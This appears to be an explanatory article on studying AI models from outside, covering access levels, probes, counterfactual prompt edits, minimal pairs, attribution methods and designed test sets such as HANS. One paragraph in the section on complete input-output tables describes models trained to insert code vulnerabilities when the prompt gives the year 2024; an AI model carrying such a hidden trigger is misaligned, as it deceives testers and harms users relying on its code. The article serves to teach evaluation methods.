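# Studying an AI model from outside: designed inputs, probes and transplanted activations

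## What can be observed from outside, and what "encodes" means

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, but training adjusts the weights automatically, and nobody can tell by looking at them what the model has learned. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Much of it traces what the model's components pass to one another. Other methods study the model without tracing its mechanism. Some send it carefully chosen inputs and measure the outputs. Others copy a vector of numbers out of the model and test what a second program can recover from it. Both kinds usually take less work than a full account of the mechanism, and the first works even on models whose weights a company keeps secret. How much a result shows depends on what the investigator could observe and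 on what the word "encodes" means in the conclusion.

### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands. The model turns each token into a vector, and a stack of layers then updates the vectors one layer at a time. In a transformer, the design behind current chatbots, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its result to what was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, write the update as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

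h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ stands for the vectors after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ for the running total after attention adds its output. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces while the model processes an input. Unlike the weights, activations are computed anew for each input.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet" and only three continuations matter: "are" with a logit of 2, "is" with 1 and "were" with 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between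 logits. A gap of 1 always makes the higher-scoring token 2.72 times as probable as the other. The model then picks a token, often at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Someone using a chatbot sees only the tokens it picked.

### Five levels of access

How much of this an investigator can access varies widely. The table lists the levels of access to the target model, the model under study.

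| Access | What the investigator can do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send inputs and read the replies | Behaviour, with frequencies estimated from repeated sampling |
| Probabilities | See the logits or probabilities behind each token | Exact figures from one query, even for tokens that almost never appear |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Behaviour that ordinary prompts fail to bring out |
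| Reading activations | Copy internal vectors out of the model | Tests of what another program can recover from them |
| Writing activations | Put altered vectors back and let the run continue | Tests of what the model's output depends on |

The first two rows are black-box access, in which the investigator sees the model's inputs and outputs but not its weights or activations. Seeing output probabilities rather than only text makes a large difference. Suppose a model gives a certain one-token answer 1% of the time. An investigator who sees only text and sends the prompt 1,000 times will get that answer about 10 times, give or take 3, while one who sees probabilities can read the 1% from a single query.

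Colour names for the higher levels of access cause confusion because papers define them differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count seeing probabilities, fine-tuning on custom data and reading activations as "grey-box" access, and changing internal states as "white-box". In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but no access to model internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning in a separate category, "outside-the-box". If an audit reports only "grey-box access", readers can't tell what the auditors were able to do, so it is safer to list the specific kinds of access they had.

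Commercial customers do not gain these levels of access in order either. According to *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, customers can request token probabilities only when the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra does not offer that setting, so its customers get only text. OpenAI also stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations new to the service on 7 May 2026, and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has all five levels of access at once, which is why so much of the research on activations uses such models.

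### Why tests on activations belong with tests on outputs

The last two rows of the table seem to have little to do with black-box testing. In *How LLMs Might Think*, the philosophers Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) define a black-box strategy as interpreting a system by its inputs and outputs alone. They count probing, in which a small classifier learns to predict some property from activations, among the ways of uncovering inner mechanisms. Barez and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a probe by itself shows only what can be decoded from an activation, and that it becomes part of a mechanistic analysis once someone uses its result to intervene on the model.

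The second line fits the evidence better. A probe receives a vector and returns a label, and the investigator judges the vector by the labels that come out. The same is true when the probe is replaced by another network or by a language model that describes the vector in words. A probe that is right 95% of the time doesn't show how the earlier layers built the vector or what the later layers do with it. The investigator is still reasoning from inputs and outputs, as when studying a whole chatbot, and can make the same mistakes.

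By 2018, researchers in language processing were studying neural networks both by manipulating their inputs and by decoding knowledge from their internal vectors. These were two of the four main themes at that year's BlackboxNLP workshop, which drew 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*).

### Three claims in one word

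"The model encodes X" can mean that X is decodable, that X is used, or that the model computes by way of X. A toy model small enough to check by hand shows how far apart these are. It receives two digits, a and b, and returns 1 if their sum is odd and 0 if it is even. Here are two programs that do the job:

```
def add_first(a, b):
    s = a + b
    return s % 2

def compare(a, b):
    p = a % 2
    q = b % 2
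    return int(p != q)
```

The expression "% 2" gives the remainder after division by 2, which is 1 for odd numbers. The first program adds the digits and checks the total. The second checks each digit and then compares the two results. Here X stands for "the first digit is odd", and the stored digits serve as the model's first activation.

X is decodable from that activation in both programs, because anyone who has the digit can work out whether it is odd. Many other properties of the digit are decodable too, such as whether it is larger than 4.

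X is also used in both. When the inputs are 3 and 4, the output is 1. Overwriting the stored 3 with a 2 changes the output to 0, as predicted. Overwriting the 3 with a 7, which is large but still odd, leaves the output at 1, so the size of the digit is decodable but unused. The choice of replacement matters because an 8 would have changed both size and oddness and flipped the output, and a careless investigator would have concluded that the model uses size.

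Only the second program computes its output by way of X. It has a step, p, whose value is exactly X, and flipping p flips the output. No step in the first program has that value. Its total, s, gives almost no information about X. The best possible guess about X from s is right for 55 of the 100 pairs of digits, while a coin flip would be right for 50 on average. Overwriting the stored digits produces identical results in both programs, so the experiment that established use cannot establish this third claim.

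Both boundaries appear in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which compares the study of artificial networks with neuroscience. It distinguishes information that is merely decodable from information that later stages use, and a part's causal relevance from its causal role. For example, briefly silencing one song region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the singing recovers. The sudden loss came partly from disturbance to downstream circuits, so it was poor evidence of what the region itself does. Hu and colleagues argue that to establish a part's role, an investigator has to state which operation it performs and derive predictions that rival accounts do not share.

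Decodability also depends on the reader. Suppose the toy model stores a digit as a single number from 0 to 9. A linear classifier can only set a cut-off, which correctly classifies at most 6 of the 10 digits as odd or even, while a lookup table gets all 10 right. If the model instead stores ten numbers, one for each possible digit, the linear classifier also gets all 10 right, even though the information is the same. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) uses "encoding" in a narrow sense that doesn't depend on the reader, in which an activation encodes a property if the mutual information between them, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, exceeds some small threshold. It defines decodability relative to a family of readers and a tolerance for error, and use as a property of the function that computes the output from the activation.

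In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out that signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but a linear decoder cannot find it until further processing reshapes them. They also observe that researchers disagree about whether decodable but unused information should be called a "representation". Readers therefore cannot assume that a paper whose headline says a model "represents" something is claiming that the model uses that information.

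Reports of decodability often use two scores, accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is meaningful only relative to a baseline, the accuracy achievable without the activation. If 90% of the examples have the same label, a classifier that always gives that label is right 90% of the time, so only accuracy above 90% is evidence of decodability. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

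Always guessing the most common label is often too weak a baseline. On an arithmetic task, *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) found that classifiers could recover certain remainders from the raw input digits, with no network involved. Classifiers could also decode the remainders, well above chance, from an untrained language model with random weights. The same problem arises in the toy model, where the input shows whether the first digit is odd, so a classifier can decode this from any activation that copies the input.

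Trained models also carry information that accounts for very little of their activations. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) compared ordinary probes with the reverse approach, rebuilding the activations from a list of known features. In a model tuned to recognise speakers, a probe could still identify speech sounds from the top layers, although features describing those sounds contributed almost nothing to the rebuilt activations. In a model tuned to transcribe speech, the same was true of the speaker's identity. A good probe score is therefore weak evidence that a property is important. However, the comparison measures only how much of the activation a property explains, and a small contribution could still matter to the output.

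### One table, two computations

The two toy programs also show the limit of what outputs alone can reveal. The programs agree on all 100 possible inputs, so an investigator who recorded every answer would know the whole function but could not tell which program had computed it. For some kinds of network, mathematicians can prove what a complete table of inputs and outputs determines, but in general it does not determine the steps of the computation.

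Trained networks show the same thing. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studied small networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a 12-hour dial, so that 8 + 6 = 2. Earlier work had found such networks using one procedure, the Clock, but this paper found that networks of similar structure favoured a qualitatively different one, the Pizza. Changing the width or the strength of attention could switch a network from one to the other. It is now less certain how different the two procedures are, because *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that both kinds of network carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, despite their low-level differences. Whether two networks "compute the same way" therefore depends on how finely someone describes the computation, and anyone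 making a claim of the third kind has to state the level of detail.

A table is also complete only for the outputs that someone chose to record. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) constructs two four-unit systems, one with feedback between its units and one a simple chain. Two time steps after the input, both systems have the same output probabilities from each of the 16 starting states, and the output matches the input 57.8% of the time. They differ internally on a measure of integration, which is 0.28 bits for the first system and zero for the chain. A reading taken after one step or after three does distinguish them. An investigator should therefore consider what else could be measured from outside before concluding that outside tests cannot distinguish two explanations.

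No one could build the complete table for a real language model anyway. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different prompts of just 20 tokens, and Charnock and colleagues cite the size of the input space as a reason sampling alone cannot support high confidence. A model can behave quite differently on the prompts no one has tested. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who sent only 2023 prompts, however many, would have seen no sign of the second behaviour.

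## Changing one part of an input and measuring the output

An investigator who suspected that the year affected the code in that experiment could change 2023 to 2024 in one prompt and leave every other word the same. This is a counterfactual edit, which needs only text access and tests whether a behaviour changes when part of the input does.

### The procedure

1. Name the behaviour as a yes-or-no question that someone can answer from a single response, and keep the wording fixed from then on.
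2. List the rival causes, including dull ones such as the length of the prompt.
3. For each cause, write an edit that removes it and leaves its rivals in place.
4. Add a control edit, which changes about as much text but keeps the suspected cause. If the behaviour disappears here too, it may simply be fragile.
5. Sample many responses to the original prompt and to each edited one, at the same settings.
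6. Compare the rates, allowing for sampling error.
7. Repeat the test on fresh inputs that share the suspected cause.

### Why Gemma misread a function

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe a case that shows most of these steps. A user asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with published weights, to explain an animation script that contained this function:

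```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` returns a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and `Math.floor` rounds down. `randomNum(10, 2)` therefore adds 2 to a whole number from 0 to 9, giving a result from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

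The error rates are 0.867 and 0.033, a difference of 0.833. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two rates is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

With 30 responses on each side, this gives 0.833 ± 0.138, or about 0.70 to 0.97. The formula is rough when a rate is close to 0 or 1. Newcombe's method is more accurate for such rates and gives 0.62 to 0.92. By either method, the renaming had a large effect.

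The investigator also tried other edits. The table gives the number of wrong answers for each, mostly worked out from percentages.

| Edit to the prompt | Wrong out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 1 |
| Parameters renamed "multiplier" and "offset" | 3 |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 5 |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 2 |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 17 |
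| Parameters renamed "range" and "offset" | 6 |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 28 |
| Request to find bugs added | 13 |
| Comment added on what "max" and "min" do | 22 |

The error is at least as common without the surrounding script, so the script isn't necessary to produce it. Not every renaming fixes the error. "Upper" and "lower" replace the same words as "a" and "b" but leave 17 errors, so they work as a control edit. The explanation that best fits these results is that the two names together suggest the limits of a range, and Gemma follows the names instead of the arithmetic.

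A closely related possibility is that Gemma mistook the function for a standard JavaScript recipe for random numbers. That recipe multiplies by max − min instead of max, and its results do stay below max. Renaming the parameters makes this mistake less likely as well. An edit that kept the names but made the formula look less like the recipe would help separate the two explanations.

The investigator, itself a language model, was too quick to dismiss another explanation, that Gemma was reluctant to point out a bug. It marked this idea "refuted" because errors persisted when the prompt asked for bugs. But errors fell from 26 to 13 out of 30, a drop of 43 percentage points with an interval of 22 to 65. Reluctance therefore can't be the whole cause, but it may be part of it. Asking for bugs may also have worked by making Gemma check the code more carefully. With the explanatory comment, errors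 fell by 13 points, with an interval of −7 to 33, so 30 responses are too few to tell whether it helped.

The pipeline also counts errors with a yes-or-no question that can't distinguish responses that give the right range from those that give no range, since both count as free of the error. In the write-up, the investigator treats all 29 error-free responses to the renamed version as correct, though the count alone can't show that. Reading the responses, or separately counting those that give no range, would show how many were correct.

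Each row of the table covers a single prompt. The interval describes what Gemma would do if someone sampled that prompt many more times, not how it would respond to other functions. To show that suggestive names mislead Gemma in general, an investigator would need to test many functions, each with and without such names, and count each function, rather than each response, as one observation. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025), a guide for psychologists, also recommends varying wording, order and punctuation, and using test items that were not in the training data.

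### Automating the search

Karvonen and colleagues found the case with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an investigation pipeline run by language models. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, flags unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time and writes a yes-or-no question for each behaviour. An Opus agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments per behaviour, editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses each time, while a third model answers the question for every response. Finally, a judging step scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

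One investigation costs about $1 to $2 in Opus fees, and a run over 4,714 prompts costs about $3,300. Qwen3.5-397B, used as the investigator, produced successful investigations for less than a tenth of the cost.

CHIVE also turns the experiments into test questions, which Karvonen and colleagues used to compare interpretability tools. Each question gives a claim that an edit changes the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. The pipeline labels the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and drops cases in between.

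The upper threshold is strict. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect, two batches of 30 will differ by 50 points or more about once in 7,000 comparisons. The lower threshold gives less assurance, because at rates near one half, a measured change of 15 points is compatible with a true change of 40. The same project's training data used batches of 10, which have a margin of error of about 44 points either way. Measuring a difference to within 10 points takes about 190 responses to each version.

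CHIVE measures a behaviour's baseline rate on the same 30 responses that led Opus to flag it. Behaviours that happened to be common in that batch are more likely to be flagged, so the baseline will tend to be too high. Larger batches would only reduce this bias, but measuring the baseline on a fresh batch would avoid it. The bias hardly matters for a drop from 26 to 1, but it could matter for a behaviour near the 30% cut-off.

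Three filters then remove poor test questions. The first drops behaviours with only a vague cause, such as a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after trivial edits. In the second, an agent recreates each edit from a short description of its intent and checks that the effect recurs. The third removes confounded edits, which changed more than one thing, and the model that flags them isn't shown the experiment's result. The second and third filters each keep about 90% of what reaches them. For Gemma-3-27B, the pipeline cut 4,433 claims to 1,294, partly by balancing true and false claims.

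Letting a language model choose its own experiments saves labour and can also help the model learn more from them. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, asked GPT-4o to work out hidden programs, formal languages and equations from their inputs and outputs. It stopped improving after about ten randomly chosen examples, but did better when it could pick further inputs itself. A copy of GPT-4o that received the same inputs as ready-made data did worse than the one that had chosen them, so part of the gain came from testing its own hypotheses. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may make better use of examples they did not choose.

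### Minimal pairs

When an investigator can see probabilities, one pass over each input replaces all that sampling. Suppose the question is whether a model follows English subject-verb agreement. "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is" form a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the feature being tested. The score is

Δ = log p(acceptable) − log p(unacceptable)

A positive score counts as correct. The log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the shared opening words cancel out. With the logits given earlier, Δ is 1.

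In 2016, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg tested subject-verb agreement in recurrent networks by comparing the probabilities of singular and plural verb forms. Marvin and Linzen extended the approach to other constructions in 2018, and the 2020 benchmark BLiMP covers 67 kinds of grammatical contrast in English. The same comparison works outside grammar. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) used it on 192 short passages, comparing the probability of an object's original location with that of its final one.

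Comparing pairs is necessary because a sentence can be improbable for reasons that have nothing to do with grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, separate two of them, the probability that anyone would want to express the message and the probability of an error in expressing it. Under their assumptions,

log p(acceptable) ≈ log P(m)

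log p(unacceptable) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

where P(m) is the probability of the message, ε is the small chance of an error, and A is roughly constant across pairs. Subtracting the second line from the first removes the message and leaves −log ε − log A, which depends on the error.

The cancellation fails if the two sentences suggest different messages, so even a pair that differs by one letter can be a bad test of grammar. For example, GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

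Leivada and colleagues had objected that if probability reflected grammar, some cut-off should separate good sentences from bad ones without comparing them in pairs. No cut-off works well. In tests with GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, accuracy on pairs was about 80%, but the AUROC for unpaired sentences never exceeded 0.75, even with corrections for length and word frequency. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues reply that their account predicts this, since messages vary far more in probability than errors do. A sceptic would have predicted the same result, so it doesn't favour either side. Their other predictions test the account better. The log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, and the correlation weakened as the sentences' meanings drifted apart. Differences in probability also correlated with differences in human ratings, but the expected weakening of this second correlation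 appeared in English and not clearly in Chinese.

Pairing also removes most of the effect of word frequency. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, rebuilt BLiMP's pairs with progressively rarer nouns, verbs and adjectives. The sentences became much less probable, but the accuracy of base models (those without later training to follow instructions) fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the most common and the rarest words. The losses were concentrated in contrasts that depend on knowing a particular word. For example, accuracy fell by 14 points on one kind of passive sentence that requires knowing whether a verb can take an object.

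Some of that loss came from the test itself. Three native speakers judged a sample of the pairs, and on the kinds of pairs where models declined, the share the speakers couldn't decide rose from 15.6% to 32.5%. Keeping only the pairs that at least two speakers supported reduced the models' decline, measured by yes-or-no questions, from 6.7 points to 4.2.

Even with well-built pairs, researchers must choose how to score the results. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, tested 19 models on 1,444 pairs. They used subject-verb agreement as the control because they expected models to handle it, and average accuracy was 95.1%. On the vocative, the form a name takes when someone is addressed, average accuracy was 15.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so the models picked the wrong form far more often than chance.

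Vocative forms tend to contain more tokens, and each extra token lowers a sentence's total score. Dividing each total by the sentence's number of tokens raised average accuracy to 32.3%, so length explains part of the result. But for one model adapted to Ukrainian, the same correction raised accuracy from 56% to 95%. Whether that model appears to have learned the vocative therefore depends almost entirely on which score is used. The correction can also favour the longer sentence when the extra token is easy to predict, so a careful investigator would report both scores. The 300 vocative pairs use only eight sentence frames, so they are less informative than 300 independent tests.

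### Measuring a preference or asking for it

Instead of measuring probabilities, an investigator can show the model a sentence and ask whether it is good English, or show it two versions and ask which is better. This works even when the model's probabilities aren't available, and it resembles how linguists question people. But the model must also understand the question and report a preference, so a wrong answer has more than one possible cause.

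In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared reading a model's probabilities directly with asking it three kinds of question about word prediction, plausibility and grammar. They tested six models, three versions each of Flan-T5 and GPT-3/3.5. Direct measurement nearly always did best. The further a question was from predicting the next word, the less closely the answers matched the measured probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

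More recent models complicate the ranking. In tests by White and Arase, the version of Gemma-4-31B trained to follow instructions gave the right sentence the higher probability only 58.9% of the time. It scored 88.3% when they instead asked it a question about each sentence and compared its probabilities of answering "Yes". The base version scored 77.4% by probability and 81.1% by question. White and Arase suggest that training on dialogue changes the probability a model gives a sentence on its own, for reasons unrelated to grammar. A smaller base model, Gemma-4-E4B, did better by probability (77.3%) than by question (52.9%). A low score on either method is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

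When a model is asked to choose between two sentences, their order can also affect its answer. Babarytskyi and colleagues showed each pair twice, swapping sentences A and B. Ten of the 19 models chose the same sentence both times on fewer than 5% of pairs, so they almost always gave the same letter. Random choice would have given about 50%. Gemma-3-12B's base version was consistent on only 19% of pairs, yet scored 84.6% on the questions. Babarytskyi and colleagues attribute such scores to a preference for one position and recommend ignoring them.

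That goes too far, because their score averages the two orders. Suppose a model prefers the letter A by 3, in log probability, and the correct sentence by 0.5. The margin in favour of the correct sentence is 3.5 when it comes first and −2.5 when it comes second. The model answers A both times, but the average still favours the correct sentence by 0.5. A model with only a preference for position would average out to about 50% accuracy, so 84.6% suggests that the probabilities carry information about grammar. Someone who saw only the chosen letter would miss that information. With text-only access, an investigator should ask in both orders and discard the inconsistent answers, or sample often enough to estimate the probabilities.

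Even accurate answers don't show that a model is drawing on its own preferences. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) tested 21 models with both methods and found high accuracy on each. But a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than would be expected of answers from another model with nearly identical knowledge.

Models can also be wrong about what affects their answers. Karvonen and colleagues showed models a dispute that included the user's opinion, and asked whether removing the opinion would change the model's verdict. Qwen3-8B always answered yes and Qwen3.5-397B always answered no, whatever the true effect. Both improved after training on thousands of edits whose effects had been measured. But in a separate test on two small models, a model trained on the other's data predicted the other's behaviour as well as the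 other model predicted its own.

The reasons a model gives without being asked can also be wrong. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and cited the show's popularity in its written reasoning. When the investigator moved the show from first to last on the list, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses.

### When nobody has guessed the cause

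A counterfactual edit tests a cause that somebody has already thought of. To find candidates without guessing, an investigator can mask parts of the input at random and see which ones matter. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many copies of an input, each with a random selection of words hidden, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

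output ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Copies that resemble the original count for more. The weight wᵢ estimates how much word i contributes.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are another way to divide the output among the words. A word's value is the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words one at a time. The values add up exactly to the difference between the output for the full input and the output for the empty one. Fifty words have about 10¹⁵ subsets, so software estimates the values from a sample.

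To calculate Shapley values from the randomNum results, we can treat the names "max" and "min" as the features and neutral names as their absence. Starting from neutral names, adding "max" raises errors from 1 to 2 out of 30. If "min" is already there, adding "max" raises them from 5 to 26. These rises of 1 and 21 average 11, so the Shapley value of "max" is 11/30, or 0.37. For "min", the rises are 4 and 24, which average 14, so its Shapley value is 14/30, or 0.47. The two values add up to 0.83, the full difference in error rate between using neutral names and using both "max" and "min".

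Neither name causes many errors without the other, but these numbers make it look as though each causes a good share by itself. LIME's formula has the same problem. Fitted to these four results with equal weights, it gives the same 0.37 and 0.47. It predicts an error rate of 23% with "max" alone, where the real rate was 7%, and an impossible −13% with neutral names. A formula that only adds separate contributions can't represent an effect that depends on both names together.

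Every version of the function in this example was ordinary code, but masking text at random usually produces broken sentences, and a model's reaction to a broken sentence may be weak evidence of how it handled the original. *Noiser* (2025) contrasts text with images, where hiding a small patch usually leaves a recognisable picture, while substituting even one token can make a sentence unlike the model's usual input. Shapley values average over many such broken sentences. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that when an edit flipped a model's answer, SHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, did not always give the edited words the highest scores.

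One remedy is to choose better replacements. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) presents software that lets the user treat a phrase like "Palm Coast" as one feature and choose what replaces it, such as another city instead of a blank. Other methods have a language model fill the gaps. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes one called CREST, which masks the words that matter most to a prediction and then rewrites them into a realistic alternative. *LIME-LLM* (2026) keeps LIME's masks but has a language model fill them with fluent text, and reports AUROC scores 34% to 135% higher than standard LIME's across its tasks.

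Fluent replacements bring back the problem of confounded edits, because a language model that is free to paraphrase may change tone and syntax along with the target word. LIME-LLM limits this by allowing changes only to the masked words. Even so, a word with a high score is best treated as a candidate for the list of rival causes in step 2, which a separate edit and its control can then test.

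## Building inputs on which rival explanations disagree

Sometimes two explanations of a model's behaviour predict the same answer on nearly every input an investigator has. Editing or masking those inputs may never distinguish between the explanations, so the investigator has to build an input for which they predict different answers.

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could reach this answer by working out who paid whom, or by following a crude rule of answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first.

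An answer favours one explanation over another only if the first explanation made that answer more probable. Suppose we ask a model whether "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model that works out who paid whom might say yes 95% of the time, and so might a model that follows the rule of saying yes whenever the first sentence contains all the main words of the second. The ratio between these probabilities is 1, and it is still 1 after a thousand answers, so more examples of this kind won't show which the model does. Swapping the two people in the first sentence gives "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but does not imply that the actor paid the judge. If a model that works out who paid whom would say yes to this pair 5% of the time, and a model that follows the rule would say yes 95% of the time, a single yes favours the rule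 by 19 to 1.

### Word overlap

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS from 30,000 sentence pairs. The second sentence in each pair uses only words from the first, and it follows from the first in half of the pairs. They tested four models trained on MNLI, a standard collection with 392,702 training pairs. The overlap rule, which is to assume that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first, gives the right answer on 2,158 of the MNLI training pairs and the wrong one on only 261. A model that got only those 261 wrong would score 99.93%, so a test set with the same mix could hardly reveal whether a model uses the rule.

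BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On the HANS pairs that rearrange words, it was right 95% of the time when the rule gave the right answer and 16% of the time when the rule gave the wrong one, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT got none of the simplest swaps right, such as "The judge called the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer called the judge".

McCoy and colleagues also addressed several less interesting explanations. They chose nouns that made sense as the subject or object of each verb, so plausibility gave no clue. Where a pair depended on how a particular verb behaves, they used verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction. Crowd workers were only 76% accurate but did about equally well on both halves, and three linguists averaged 97%. Retraining BERT with 30,000 extra pairs like those in HANS raised its accuracy to about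 100% on both halves, so BERT's design didn't prevent it from learning the task.

However, retraining could replace one shortcut with another. In one experiment, whenever the first sentence of an extra training pair was passive, it did not imply the second. BERT then scored 0% on pairs where a passive first sentence did imply the second, probably because it had learned to answer no to passives.

HANS lacks control pairs with incomplete overlap. The overlap is complete in every pair, so a model that answers yes to any short, simple pair would get the same scores as one that follows the overlap rule. An investigator could test this by changing the second sentence from "The actor paid the judge" to "The actor paid the banker" and keeping the first sentence the same. If the yes answers disappear, overlap is the better explanation. BERT is also small and old by current standards, so its failures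 don't show how a new model would do.

### Cats with elephant skin

A photograph of a cat shows the cat's outline and its fur, and a classifier that labels the photograph correctly could depend on either. Researchers have argued since 2018 about which matters more. Most of the argument is about convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small filters across an image, and especially the widely used ResNet-50. These networks learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

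Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tested networks on images with the texture removed. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings. But their training had included no such images, and CNNs tend to do badly on unfamiliar kinds of image, so the result didn't establish whether the networks relied on texture.

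To test whether image classifiers rely on shape or texture, researchers built cue conflicts, images in which the two indicate different categories. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten in each of 16 categories, and 48 images of textures, three per category. All four networks in the study classified every one of these correctly. The researchers then used a style transfer algorithm to repaint each object with a texture from another image, producing, for example, a cat with an elephant's skin. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of shape and texture categories, 1,280 in total. In 80 of these the two categories were the same, which left 1,200 with a conflict.

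The score is the share of shape answers among those that match either cue:

shape score = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Here n_s is the number of answers that name the shape's category, and n_t is the number that name the texture's. People, who saw each image for a fifth of a second, scored 95.9%. ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. Geirhos and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which the styles of random paintings replaced the original textures. Its score rose to 81%, so the preference for texture depended on the training images and was not fixed by the network's design.

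### Problems with the images and the score

The score ignores answers that match neither cue. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%. Its score is 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. A model that names the shape in 80% of images and the texture in 20% gets the same score, although the first model's answer matches neither cue in 90% of images.

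Restricting the possible answers also changes the score. If a model's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", removing "rabbit" from the list changes its answer to "cat". Kim and colleagues measured this effect across a range of CNNs. With all ImageNet classes allowed, the networks named the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. With the restricted list, they named the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. A shape score calculated from these averages rises from 16% to 40% for the same networks.

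The images have problems too. Style transfer defines shape and texture by a neural network's internal features, which don't match what people mean by those words. Kim and colleagues found that outlines from the texture image sometimes survive in the finished picture. The two cues can also differ greatly in strength. In one image of a keyboard with an elephant's texture, the keyboard is unrecognisable.

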